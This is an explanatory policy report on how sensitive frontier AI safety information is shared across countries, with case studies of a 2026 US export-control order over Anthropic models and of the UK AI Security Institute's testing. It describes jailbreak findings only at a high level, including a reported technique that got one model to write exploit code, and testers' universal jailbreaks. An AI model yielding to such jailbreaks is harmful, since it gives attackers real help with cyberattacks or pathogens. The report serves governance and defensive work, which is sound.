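# International sharing of sensitive frontier AI safety information and who qualifies for access

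## What is shared, who holds it and what eligibility means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, most of them in the United States, build these models, and a few government bodies, mainly American and British, test them. Both groups learn about the models' dangers, and this knowledge would help defenders in other countries but could also help an attacker or a competitor. No general international rule determines who abroad may receive this sensitive safety information. Companies and governments decide case by case, and sometimes reverse their decisions within weeks.

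Suppose an AI company in California finds that a certain way of wording requests gets its newest model to give real help with a dangerous pathogen. Its engineers expect the fix to take two weeks. Testers in London and Tokyo want the details because other companies' models may have the same flaw, and officials in Brussels want them because Europeans will soon be using the model. If the company tells nobody, the flaw may go unnoticed in several other models, but sending the working prompts to everyone who asks would be close to publishing them.

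### The kinds of information, and access to the model

Sensitive safety information includes test results and test methods, and a leak of each would do a different sort of damage. Test results record what a model was able to do. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, warned that leaked results can point a hostile group toward research it would otherwise have overlooked, and results leaked before release can also show competitors how good the product is. Test methods include the questions and the techniques used to elicit dangerous abilities that a model does not readily show. Anyone who obtains these methods can use them to elicit the same abilities and cause harm.

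A jailbreak, which is a way around a model's safeguards, is more urgent because anyone with an ordinary account can use it until the company blocks it. Incident reports describe harm or a near miss that has already happened. If one leaks, the company may face lawsuits or regulatory action, and it will probably write less next time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI developers, treats fear of these consequences as a main reason companies stop sharing. A detailed account of a security breach at the company shows other attackers where to try. Attackers most want the model weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model itself. Nobody can recall stolen weights, so the thief can keep running the model privately and work on removing its safeguards.

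A tester with access to the model sends questions to the company's computers and reads the answers without holding the weights. The company can monitor this traffic and cut it off. A stolen login would let an outsider question an unreleased model until somebody noticed. But access is more useful than a document because a tester can look for things the company never thought to check.

Japan has been asking for both access to US AI models and the vulnerability findings they produce. In October 2026, AzerNEWS's *Japan may seek expanded access to US AI models*, citing the newspaper Nikkei, described a plan to make more use of American models to find weaknesses in government systems. In November, iTnews' *Japan to seek early access to software vulnerability data* reported a request to US AI firms for the findings themselves. If Japan received only the findings, it would learn about weaknesses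 only in software that others had chosen to examine.

### Who holds it, and the four routes

The companies hold the most information: their own test results, the flaws they have not yet fixed and the model weights. Government institutes hold much less. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, until February 2025 the AI Safety Institute) receives models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Most of the companies are American, but the American institute is much smaller than the British one. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year,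 about an eighth of UK AISI's. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an opinion article on US–China incident reporting, gave $15 million for the American institute and nearly $90 million for the British one.

Independent evaluators are the remaining holders. In November 2026 OpenAI named four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that would work inside its laboratories. Depending on the evaluation, the company may let them see saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Thurnherr would by default withhold proprietary datasets and algorithmic secrets from the network of government institutes. So a private firm under contract may hold material that a friendly government would not get.

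These holders share information by four routes, one of which is between companies. Since March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's member firms have had a voluntary agreement to tell one another about exploitable flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use this information only for safety and security.

Information also passes from companies to governments, and the Frontier Model Forum usefully distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is voluntary, continuous and usually goes both ways. Incident reporting starts with a specific event, goes one way to an authority, and generally fulfils a legal duty. The Forum argues that if joining a sharing scheme triggers duties to report, companies will limit what they share. Its members are the firms that would have to report, so they have an interest in keeping those duties narrow, but the incentive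 they describe is real.

In the United States, Lee and Hedlin found no federal law or rule that specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. President Trump's new AI task force announced on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026), but Lee and Hedlin point out that the task force is not a regulator and that someone would have to turn its recommendations into enforceable measures. Voluntary commitments can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores companies' published safety policies, gave one developer 25% for sharing with peers and governments because its policy did not specify what it would share or when.

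Governments also share information with each other. Britain and Canada agreed in October 2026 to exchange more on frontier AI risks and to send sensitive reporting through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*, 2026). But a government can only pass on what it knows. Lee and Hedlin make this point about the United States and China, whose companies do not currently supply the information an incident channel would need, and it also applies between allies.

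The last route is publication. At a meeting that France convened on 9 November 2026, governments and seven companies backed a text under which non-sensitive test results would go into a public directory. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French announcement. Japan took part but declined to sign, saying it was too early to favour one approach, according to El Balad's *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي لمواجهة التحديات الأمنية للذكاء الاصطناعي*. CAISI has stopped publishing its research. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that ranks better information and incident sharing second in importance, still describes organisations learning about failures and attacks in isolation and sharing the lessons inconsistently, if at all.

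### Clearance, need to know and originator control

The vocabulary for sharing sensitive AI safety information comes from governments, which shared secrets with each other long before frontier AI existed, but it fits imperfectly. A laboratory's test results are ordinarily a trade secret rather than a classified document, so a contract has to impose many of the restrictions that law imposes on state secrets.

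A clearance is an official finding that a person or a site may handle classified information. Under President Obama's 2009 order on classified information, an agency head or a delegate makes that finding about a person, who must also sign a nondisclosure agreement. Under the Council of the EU's *Security rules for protecting EU classified information* (2013), vetting assesses a person's loyalty, trustworthiness and reliability. A biologist at UK AISI who passes British vetting has a clearance and may, in principle, read classified material up to a certain level.

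Need to know is the rule that a recipient must have a task that requires the information, as well as a clearance. The biologist's colleague, who tests models for hacking skill, has the same clearance but does not get the pathogen prompts because her work does not require them. The American order defines need to know as a determination made within the US executive branch, so a foreign official can argue that she needs a classified American document, but US officials decide.

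Originator control is the rule that a recipient may not pass information to a third party without the consent of whoever supplied it. If someone in California tells someone in London about the flaw on these terms, the recipient cannot forward the message to Tokyo until the sender agrees. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has a detailed version for classified intelligence. Under ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls*, when an agency asks to pass material on, the supplier should answer within three days or explain a delay, which should not generally exceed seven days. It should answer urgent requests within 24 hours. It must justify a refusal in writing, and the agency that asked can appeal. A company holding AI test results has no such deadlines unless a contract sets them.

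ODNI also bars recipients from taking investigative, operational or legal action on the material without the supplier's advance permission. A similar rule would matter a great deal to European officials, who regulate AI companies as well as study their models. They could read about the pathogen flaw but could not open a case over it without permission, which a regulator might find intolerable. Without such a rule, the company would have an obvious reason not to disclose the flaw.

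### Six tests of eligibility

Those who decide whether a foreign recipient qualifies tend to apply some mix of six tests, not always openly. Nationality is the bluntest. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Washington wanted to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British did, "because they're American companies". By 11 October, according to a Telegraph report carried by The Straits Times, the administration had dropped its request that the companies withhold models from UK AISI before release. A nationality test is easy to apply but doesn't measure what the recipient can do. It can also restrict sharing within a company's own offices, since US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as an export.

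If eligibility depends on alliance membership, access extends from one country to a few. Canada's institute can expect to receive sensitive reports through Five Eyes channels, but Japan and the EU cannot, however good their testers are, because they are not members.

Under a security standard, access depends on whether the recipient can keep a secret. When the Council of the EU releases classified information to a foreign state, their agreement must guarantee protection at least as strict as the EU's own minimum, and the rules provide for visits to check whether the foreign safeguards work. A rejected applicant can do more to meet this test than any of the other five, by spending money on physical security and vetting.

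Need to know applies to institutions as well as individuals. A body that evaluates biological risk has a stronger claim to the pathogen prompts than a trade ministry does. The Council of the EU weighs need to know case by case, along with the nature of the information and "the measure of advantage to the Union", which concerns the EU's own interests as the provider.

Under a reciprocity test, recipients qualify if they have information to share in return. The Frontier Model Forum describes information sharing as reciprocal and therefore heavily dependent on trust. The test works well for companies that all find flaws in their own models, but poorly for a country with no developer or testing institute, because it has no findings of its own to offer.

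That country may still be exposed to the harm, and exposure is the remaining test of eligibility. Japan bases its requests for warnings largely on exposure, since the attacks are hitting Japanese systems. Secrecy law recognises this claim only narrowly. The American order lets an agency head disclose classified information to people who are otherwise ineligible when there is an imminent threat to life or to the homeland. The agency must share as little information as possible with as few people as possible, and must promptly tell the originator. A pathogen flaw that an attacker might exploit next year would probably not meet that standard.

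A recipient who qualifies once may not stay eligible, because people change jobs and institutes come under new control. The order on govinfo requires agencies to update their regular distribution lists for classified information at least once a year and recipients to report any relevant change in their status.

### The item and the recipient together

Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, gives good reason to think it is too simple to rank information from harmless to deadly, rank recipients from trusted to hostile, and match the two lists. The paper starts from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies accepted at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The companies promised to be open with the public except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit, and to share the remaining,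 more detailed information with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments". Belfield then goes item by item through what a company knows before a large training run begins.

| Item | The public | Home government | Rival companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers and the time they will have | Little reason to withhold | Helps institutes prepare | Little commercial value |
| Start and end dates of training | Lets schools and job centres prepare, at a commercial cost | Lets institutes plan their tests | Could time their own launches to compete |
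| Computing power for the run | Allows better estimates of capability, at a commercial cost | Shows whether the run crosses a legal threshold | Reveals costs and likely performance |
| Location of the computing cluster | Less detail if it would invite attack | Full detail | Reveals costs |
| Security measures | Only enough to affirm that they suffice | Full detail, including the security level | Only what is necessary, or through a third party |

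The security level in the bottom row comes from a five-step scale by the research organisation RAND. The recipient matters most for this row, because a full description of a company's security measures helps a government protect the company but also helps a thief break in. Training dates endanger nobody, but rivals can exploit them, and the company cannot tell the public without telling its rivals.

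Under competition law, sharing information widely can be legally safer than sharing it only with a few trusted recipients. Belfield argues that giving commercially sensitive information to a government, or to everyone, should raise no antitrust problem, but that passing it privately to a select group of competitors might.

Belfield's cost estimates look reasonable because companies already hold all of this information, and writing it down costs little compared with a frontier training run. For many of the hard cases, the paper lists costs and benefits that somebody "must" weigh but doesn't assign them weights. It also has no column for foreign governments, which for a company in California include those in London, Tokyo and Brussels. The word "including" in the Seoul text leaves room for sharing with them.

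The method also applies to them with little difficulty. The company could tell all three that the flaw exists, how serious it is and when to expect a fix. It could give the working prompts to biologists in London who have a secure place to keep them. If the company's engineers can build a test that shows whether another model has the flaw without revealing the pathogen details, it could offer that test to Tokyo. It might give Brussels the severity finding now and the full record after the repair. If Tokyo's engineers then found that they needed the prompts, London would have to ask California before sharing them.

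## The June 2026 order barring foreign nationals from two Anthropic models

In June 2026 a jailbreak in Anthropic's newest model led the US government to bar foreign nationals from using two versions of it, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both versions off for everyone, including Americans. The government withdrew the order after 18 days.

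### From the executive order to the end of the controls

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary process for the government to test frontier models before release. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for benchmarking how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles US signals intelligence, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners. The agencies would share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order has no provision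 for sharing them with allied governments.

The order also disclaimed any intention to require licenses for new models. But the disclaimer covered only the section on frontier models, and a later clause preserved the powers Congress had already given each department, so the Commerce Department kept its powers over exports.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and would refuse a wide range of hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and a person close to the company told Reuters that officials had approved the release, according to teiss' *US saw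 risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past those safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before exporting either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *License to model* (2026), a note by the law firm HSF Kramer, says that Commerce gave Anthropic 90 minutes. Anthropic does not mention this period and says the order took effect immediately. Either way, Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities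 in time.

In a second letter on 26 June, Lutnick dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for entities listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained fully restricted. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) places this letter one week after the first, but the letters are dated two weeks apart.

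A third letter, dated 30 June, withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The 18-day count in Baran (2026), *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, matches the dates of the first and last letters.

### The government's security reasons

In the 12 June letter, Lutnick stated Commerce's concern that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models' hacking abilities, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. He did not explain what had made this risk urgent.

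*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated a serious jailbreak that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to him, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and export controls were the last resort. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also relayed a suspicion, which Semafor had reported from unnamed sources, that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. If true, this would be the best reason for an emergency order, but Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and an Anthropic spokesperson said that the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company.

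Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later conceded that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Every other model Anthropic tested on the same task could produce the same demonstration, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in finding this. If the result is right, cutting foreigners off from Fable denied them nothing that this jailbreak exposed, though the government might still have worried that the next one would expose more.

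Anthropic eventually fixed the problem with a new classifier, a small AI system that watches requests from all users, whatever their nationality, and blocks dangerous ones. The company reported that it stopped Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* argues that the order covered all foreign nationals mainly because export control was the only legal tool immediately available. This seems the most likely explanation. Officials wanted a model withdrawn that evening, and the voluntary testing process was ten days old and existed only on paper, whereas export control law already let them restrict access by foreigners.

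### "Is informed" letters and their legal grounds

An "is informed" letter is a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, can send one without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce had used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers in China. The Anthropic letter used the same procedure to restrict access for nearly everyone in the world.

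One of Lutnick's two legal grounds was a rule that lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in listed countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the public record supports a finding of risk, given what the models can reportedly do. But the firm knows of no precedent for using the rule to require a licence for every foreign person everywhere.

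The other ground was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The provision also sets out a process of interagency consultation and public notice. In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process and, if not, what allowed him to skip it. They also asked whether other models had the same capability and who would decide when to restore access, and requested answers by 26 June.

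### Whether answering a prompt releases technology

Both grounds depend on Anthropic exporting something when a foreigner uses its model. For a user in another country, that would have to be an ordinary export, meaning a controlled item sent out of the United States. For a foreigner already there, the government relies on the deemed-export rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If an engineer in San Francisco gives controlled source code to colleagues from India and Brazil, the law treats her as having exported it to both countries.

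A "foreign person" is, broadly, any individual who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a member of a protected group such as refugees, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States.

There is a strong case that answering a prompt does not release any technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the user gets an answer but never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Mayer Brown adds that three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, treat remote use of cloud software as outside export control as long as no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website when the order was issued. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote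 Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked this power, although Congress sometimes passes laws to confirm powers that agencies already have.

The rules also exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports. The exclusion applies even though a skilled person can, with difficulty, work backwards from object code to something like the source code that programmers write and read.

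The government's most likely argument concerns distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. On this argument, letting foreigners query Fable gradually gives them Fable. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of distillation, so it would have trouble dismissing the danger. But the Harvard essay compares distillation to recovering source code from object code. If sharing object code does not count as a release merely because someone could laboriously recover the source code, it is hard to see why a chat with Fable should count as one. A rule against distillation would also presumably target customers who send enormous numbers of questions, whereas the June letter applied equally to someone in Toronto who wanted help with a contract.

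The government could also argue that the answers themselves are technology. Export rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If Fable explained to a foreign user how to build such a tool, the explanation might be a controlled export, and the user would undeniably have received it. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. But almost none of Fable's answers are like that. To justify blocking all of them, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop the dangerous ones, and that depends on the disputed question of how serious Amazon's jailbreak was. The Harvard essay also notes that Lutnick's letter named the models, not any category of answer, and did not identify the controlled items that the answers would help to build.

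The government has a much stronger case for restricting access to the model weights, which Rozenshtein calls the cleanest fit for export law. Customers never receive the weights, so this argument covers only the foreign employees at Anthropic who work with them directly. Of everyone the letter affected, Anthropic would most want those employees working on the repair.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer based in San Jose with employees in Canada, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the legal-technology company claims a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argues that the order exceeds the powers in the export-control statute. It also argues that a model's output is informational material, which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. Legion asked the court to strike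 down the order and planned to seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion also told the court that each day without Fable was eroding its ability to survive. That may be hard to prove because the model had been on sale for only three days.

The court has issued no reported ruling on the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion filed, which leaves a judge little to strike down. Legion could argue that the case is not moot because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

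### Five users on three dates

The three letters affected people differently depending on their citizenship, immigration status, location and employer. The table shows how the wording of each letter applies to five people, under Commerce's assumption that giving someone access to a model counts as an export.

| Does Anthropic need a licence to serve this person? | After 12 June | After 26 June | After 30 June |
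|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen in London | Yes, because London is a foreign destination | Yes for Fable 5; probably not for Mythos 5 if his employer is on the list | No |
| Canadian customer in Toronto | Yes | Yes for Fable 5; not for Mythos 5 if her employer is on the list | No |
| German permanent resident in San Francisco | No | No | No |
| Indian employee of Anthropic in the United States on a work visa | Yes | Yes for Fable 5; no for Mythos 5 | No |
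| British government tester in London | Yes | Yes, since reports describe only US organisations on the list | No |

Anthropic's statement described the order as a ban on foreign nationals, but Lutnick's wording covered destinations as well as people. An American would therefore need a licence while in London but not while in Boston.

The German, by contrast, is a foreign national in the ordinary sense but also a permanent resident. The export rules do not treat permanent residents as foreign persons, so Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving her throughout. She still lost access to Fable until 1 July, along with every American customer. If she had still been on a work visa, her prompts would have counted as exports to Germany, even when sent from the same desk.

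After 26 June, the Canadian in Toronto could use Mythos 5 if she worked for a listed American bank, but she could use neither model if she worked for herself, even if her work was harmless.

From 26 June, Anthropic could let the Indian employee use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, but it still needed a licence to let her use Fable 5, the version built to be safe for the public. Under the letter's wording, she could study the underlying model again but could not check whether the new classifier worked in Fable 5, the product that had caused the trouble.

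UK AISI's case bears most directly on the sharing of safety information. It had tried to break Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and CEPA, a policy institute, says it was the only non-American body with access to an earlier version of Mythos to judge its safety. The 12 June letter did not exempt UK AISI. It made no allowance for Five Eyes membership, vetting or technical skill, and applied equally to a Russian official and a British official who had helped to test the model. When Anthropic needed an outside review of its new safeguards, it turned to CAISI. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

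### Staff and customers in several countries

To follow the 12 June letter without shutting down, a company would have needed to know each user's citizenship, immigration status and current location. An employer might manage this for its own staff, but it would have to update its records whenever somebody became a permanent resident or travelled abroad. It would also have to stop an American and an Indian on the same safety team from looking at the model's output together. A foreign office would lose the model altogether, because even its American staff would be working at a foreign destination.

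Anthropic's statements do not give the number of foreign employees the order affected. Rozenshtein expects the longer-term damage to be in recruitment, because such a control would make it very difficult for American AI companies to hire the foreign researchers they depend on.

Customers would find it even harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that a business would have to check for indirect use of Claude as well as logins. Its sales software or coding tools may send requests to the model automatically, so a foreign contractor could use a restricted model without knowing it. Anthropic has announced that Tata Consultancy Services will provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries. A nationality test would require such a company to check each employee's nationality before anyone could use the model, and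 Anthropic would have to trust the result.

Switching everything off was simpler, but it also harmed people the government did not want to restrict. According to Baran, more than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that the order was hampering legitimate defensive work.

### How Commerce chose the trusted partners

The annex to the 26 June letter was a qualifying list, a list of those allowed to receive controlled information or access. A source told Reuters that it contained more than 100 companies and institutions, including many Fortune 500 companies, and that many of those listed already belonged to Project Glasswing. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that it also included government agencies. Anthropic described the members as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, which suggests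 that need was a factor in selection. Lutnick wrote only that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for "certain trusted partners", and reserved the right to change the list at any time.

Legally, this was a list of permitted exports, and an American company whose staff were all citizens working in the United States had never needed permission. But Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the organisations the government had approved, so the list also determined which Americans could have the model.

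John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech organisation, complained that nobody knew how the government had chosen these companies or why it had left out all the others, according to ARY News' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". OpenAI had just limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Keeping the names on such a list private may be justified, since an attacker would like to know who holds Mythos, but that does not justify keeping the criteria private. A hospital that was left off could not tell whether it had failed a security test, had too weak a need or had never come to anyone's attention, so it did not know what to improve.

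The executive order had envisioned a voluntary scheme in which developers and officials would choose trusted partners together. In June, the partners were chosen while Anthropic's two newest models were off the market. This probably weakened the company's bargaining position, although it could still sell its other models.

The 30 June letter ended the list's legal force but attached conditions. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reports that Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

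Anthropic also publicly committed to giving designated parts of the US government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, telling them quickly about significant jailbreaks, and sending them its misuse reports before publication. It made no such commitments to any other government. It hoped the arrangement might become a template for global coordination, but on the day the controls ended it was still coordinating with the US government over its international partners' access to Mythos 5, even though it no longer needed a licence to serve them.

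## The UK AI Security Institute and the international network of institutes

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) regularly tests American models before their public release, although Britain has no large frontier developer of its own. The institute has no legal right to test these models and relies on developers to agree. In September 2026, the White House asked two developers to delay UK AISI's testing.

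### How British testers got access to American models

The British government set up the institute in November 2023, around the time of an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park where leading developers agreed to government testing. Two years later it had tested over 30 models, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2025). Some tests came before release and some after, and all were voluntary. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on the companies' goodwill.

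The companies get free expert testing in return. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a staff of about 100 from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, who have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested. They tell the developer, which tries to fix the gaps and reports back. The safeguards seem to be getting better. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from Britain's technology department (DSIT), says that the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of request, rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next. The companies' own engineers presumably deserve much of the credit for this improvement. The testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried.

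It probably also helps that the institute's leaders come from places that companies and intelligence agencies already trust. One interim director of UK AISI had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and some of its research leaders had led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When the institute changed its name in February 2025, the technology secretary told a Commons committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks (Kyle, 2025).

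The public learns much less than the companies do. The institute's main public report pools two years of test results, and ministers are selective about naming the models it has seen. Narayan (2026), in a second answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, declined to say which companies had given early access to their latest models, because the government does not give a running commentary on testing. Five months later, however, a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been among the few bodies to get Mythos and Fable before their launch (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This selective disclosure made it hard to establish what Britain had lost in September.

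### The 2024 memorandum and the joint tests

On 1 April 2024, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, and Gina Raimondo, then US commerce secretary, signed a non-binding memorandum of understanding on cooperation between their governments. The two countries' institutes planned to build a common approach to testing, exchange staff, share information about models' capabilities and risks, and carry out at least one joint test on a publicly available model.

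They soon went beyond that last promise and, in late 2024, tested two models before release: OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each institute had access to the models and ran its own tests. To measure hacking skill, the American institute used 40 public challenges, and the British one used 47, including some it kept private. Their joint report on o1, published in December 2024 after the model's release, gave both sets of scores. o1 solved 45% of the American challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. On the British challenges at apprentice level, o1 solved 36% and the best comparison model solved 46%.

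So o1 looked like an advance on one test and a step backwards on the other, and either result alone would have given a misleading picture of the model. This is a better argument for a second tester than any in the memorandum, and it depends on both institutes having the model at about the same time.

### A network without admission rules

UK AISI's remit includes informing allied governments as well as its own. The widest forum for this is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Several governments agreed to create it at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) lists ten initial members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. By February 2026, UK AISI was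 calling the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

According to Thurnherr, members committed at the San Francisco meeting to share, "as appropriate", research findings, results from domestic evaluations, ways of interpreting tests of advanced systems, and technical tools. The phrase "as appropriate" leaves each institute free to decide what to share.

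Adan and colleagues wrote just before the meeting that the network also had no formal procedure for determining who could join or for making decisions, and was better understood as a gathering than as an organisation. They proposed three levels of membership. Core members would be countries with an established safety institute or an equivalent national body. They would have votes and access to everything the network shares, and would therefore need strong cybersecurity. Associates would be countries whose work on AI safety was at an early stage, and they would see selected material. Observers would include other governments, international organisations, universities and AI companies, and would join particular projects.

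These levels reward a government for building an institute, which it can do by spending money. The paper also suggests that particular Chinese researchers or university centres could be associates or observers if the United States and its allies did not want the Chinese government as a full member. Companies would be no more than observers, because the institutes already face criticism for being too close to them.

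Adan and colleagues' proposal doesn't settle who should see the most sensitive material. Core members would have access to all shared resources, yet the proposal also suggests keeping methods for evaluating national security risks among institutes whose countries already share intelligence. South Korea could build an excellent institute, become a core member and still not qualify to see those methods. In practice, sensitive material seems to be going through smaller groups. Britain and Canada will share their sensitive material through Five Eyes channels, and the Cabinet Office said they would also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

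### Thurnherr's two questions

Unlike Adan and colleagues, who sort the recipients, Thurnherr sorts the information. The paper starts with information that the British or American institute could usefully share with the network because it would build trust, add to other institutes' capacity or bring governments closer to agreement about the risks. The institute then asks whether it includes anything a company may regard as proprietary, and whether a leak could advance research into AI capabilities or increase national security risks. It answers each question with no, unclear or yes.

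If both answers are no, Thurnherr calls the item a "no brainer", and the institute should share it by default. Examples include lessons about how to set up an institute, standards for evaluations, definitions of an AI incident, and software such as Inspect, UK AISI's free testing platform. If neither answer is yes but at least one is unclear, the item falls into a "gray area" and the institute decides case by case. Forecasts of future models' capabilities and detailed test methods belong here. If either answer is yes, the item is in the "high trust" tier, and the institute withholds it from the network for now but may still share it with one trusted ally. Thurnherr's examples include model weights, early access to models, and detailed reports of security breaches at AI companies.

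Suppose UK AISI finds in May that an unreleased model can break into a simulated company network in three out of ten attempts, and the developer plans to release it in June. In May the result is commercially sensitive because it shows how capable an unannounced product is, and that alone is enough to prevent UK AISI from sharing it with the network. Sharing it would probably also pose a security risk, because a leak would tell a hostile intelligence service which company's weights are worth stealing.

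Once the model is released in June, any customer can try it on a similar task. The score is then not much of a commercial secret, although the developer might not want the details shared with ten governments. A leak would tell attackers something they could find out for themselves. Both answers are now less clear, so the result moves into the gray area. The institute would probably share the score and discuss with the developer how much detail to add.

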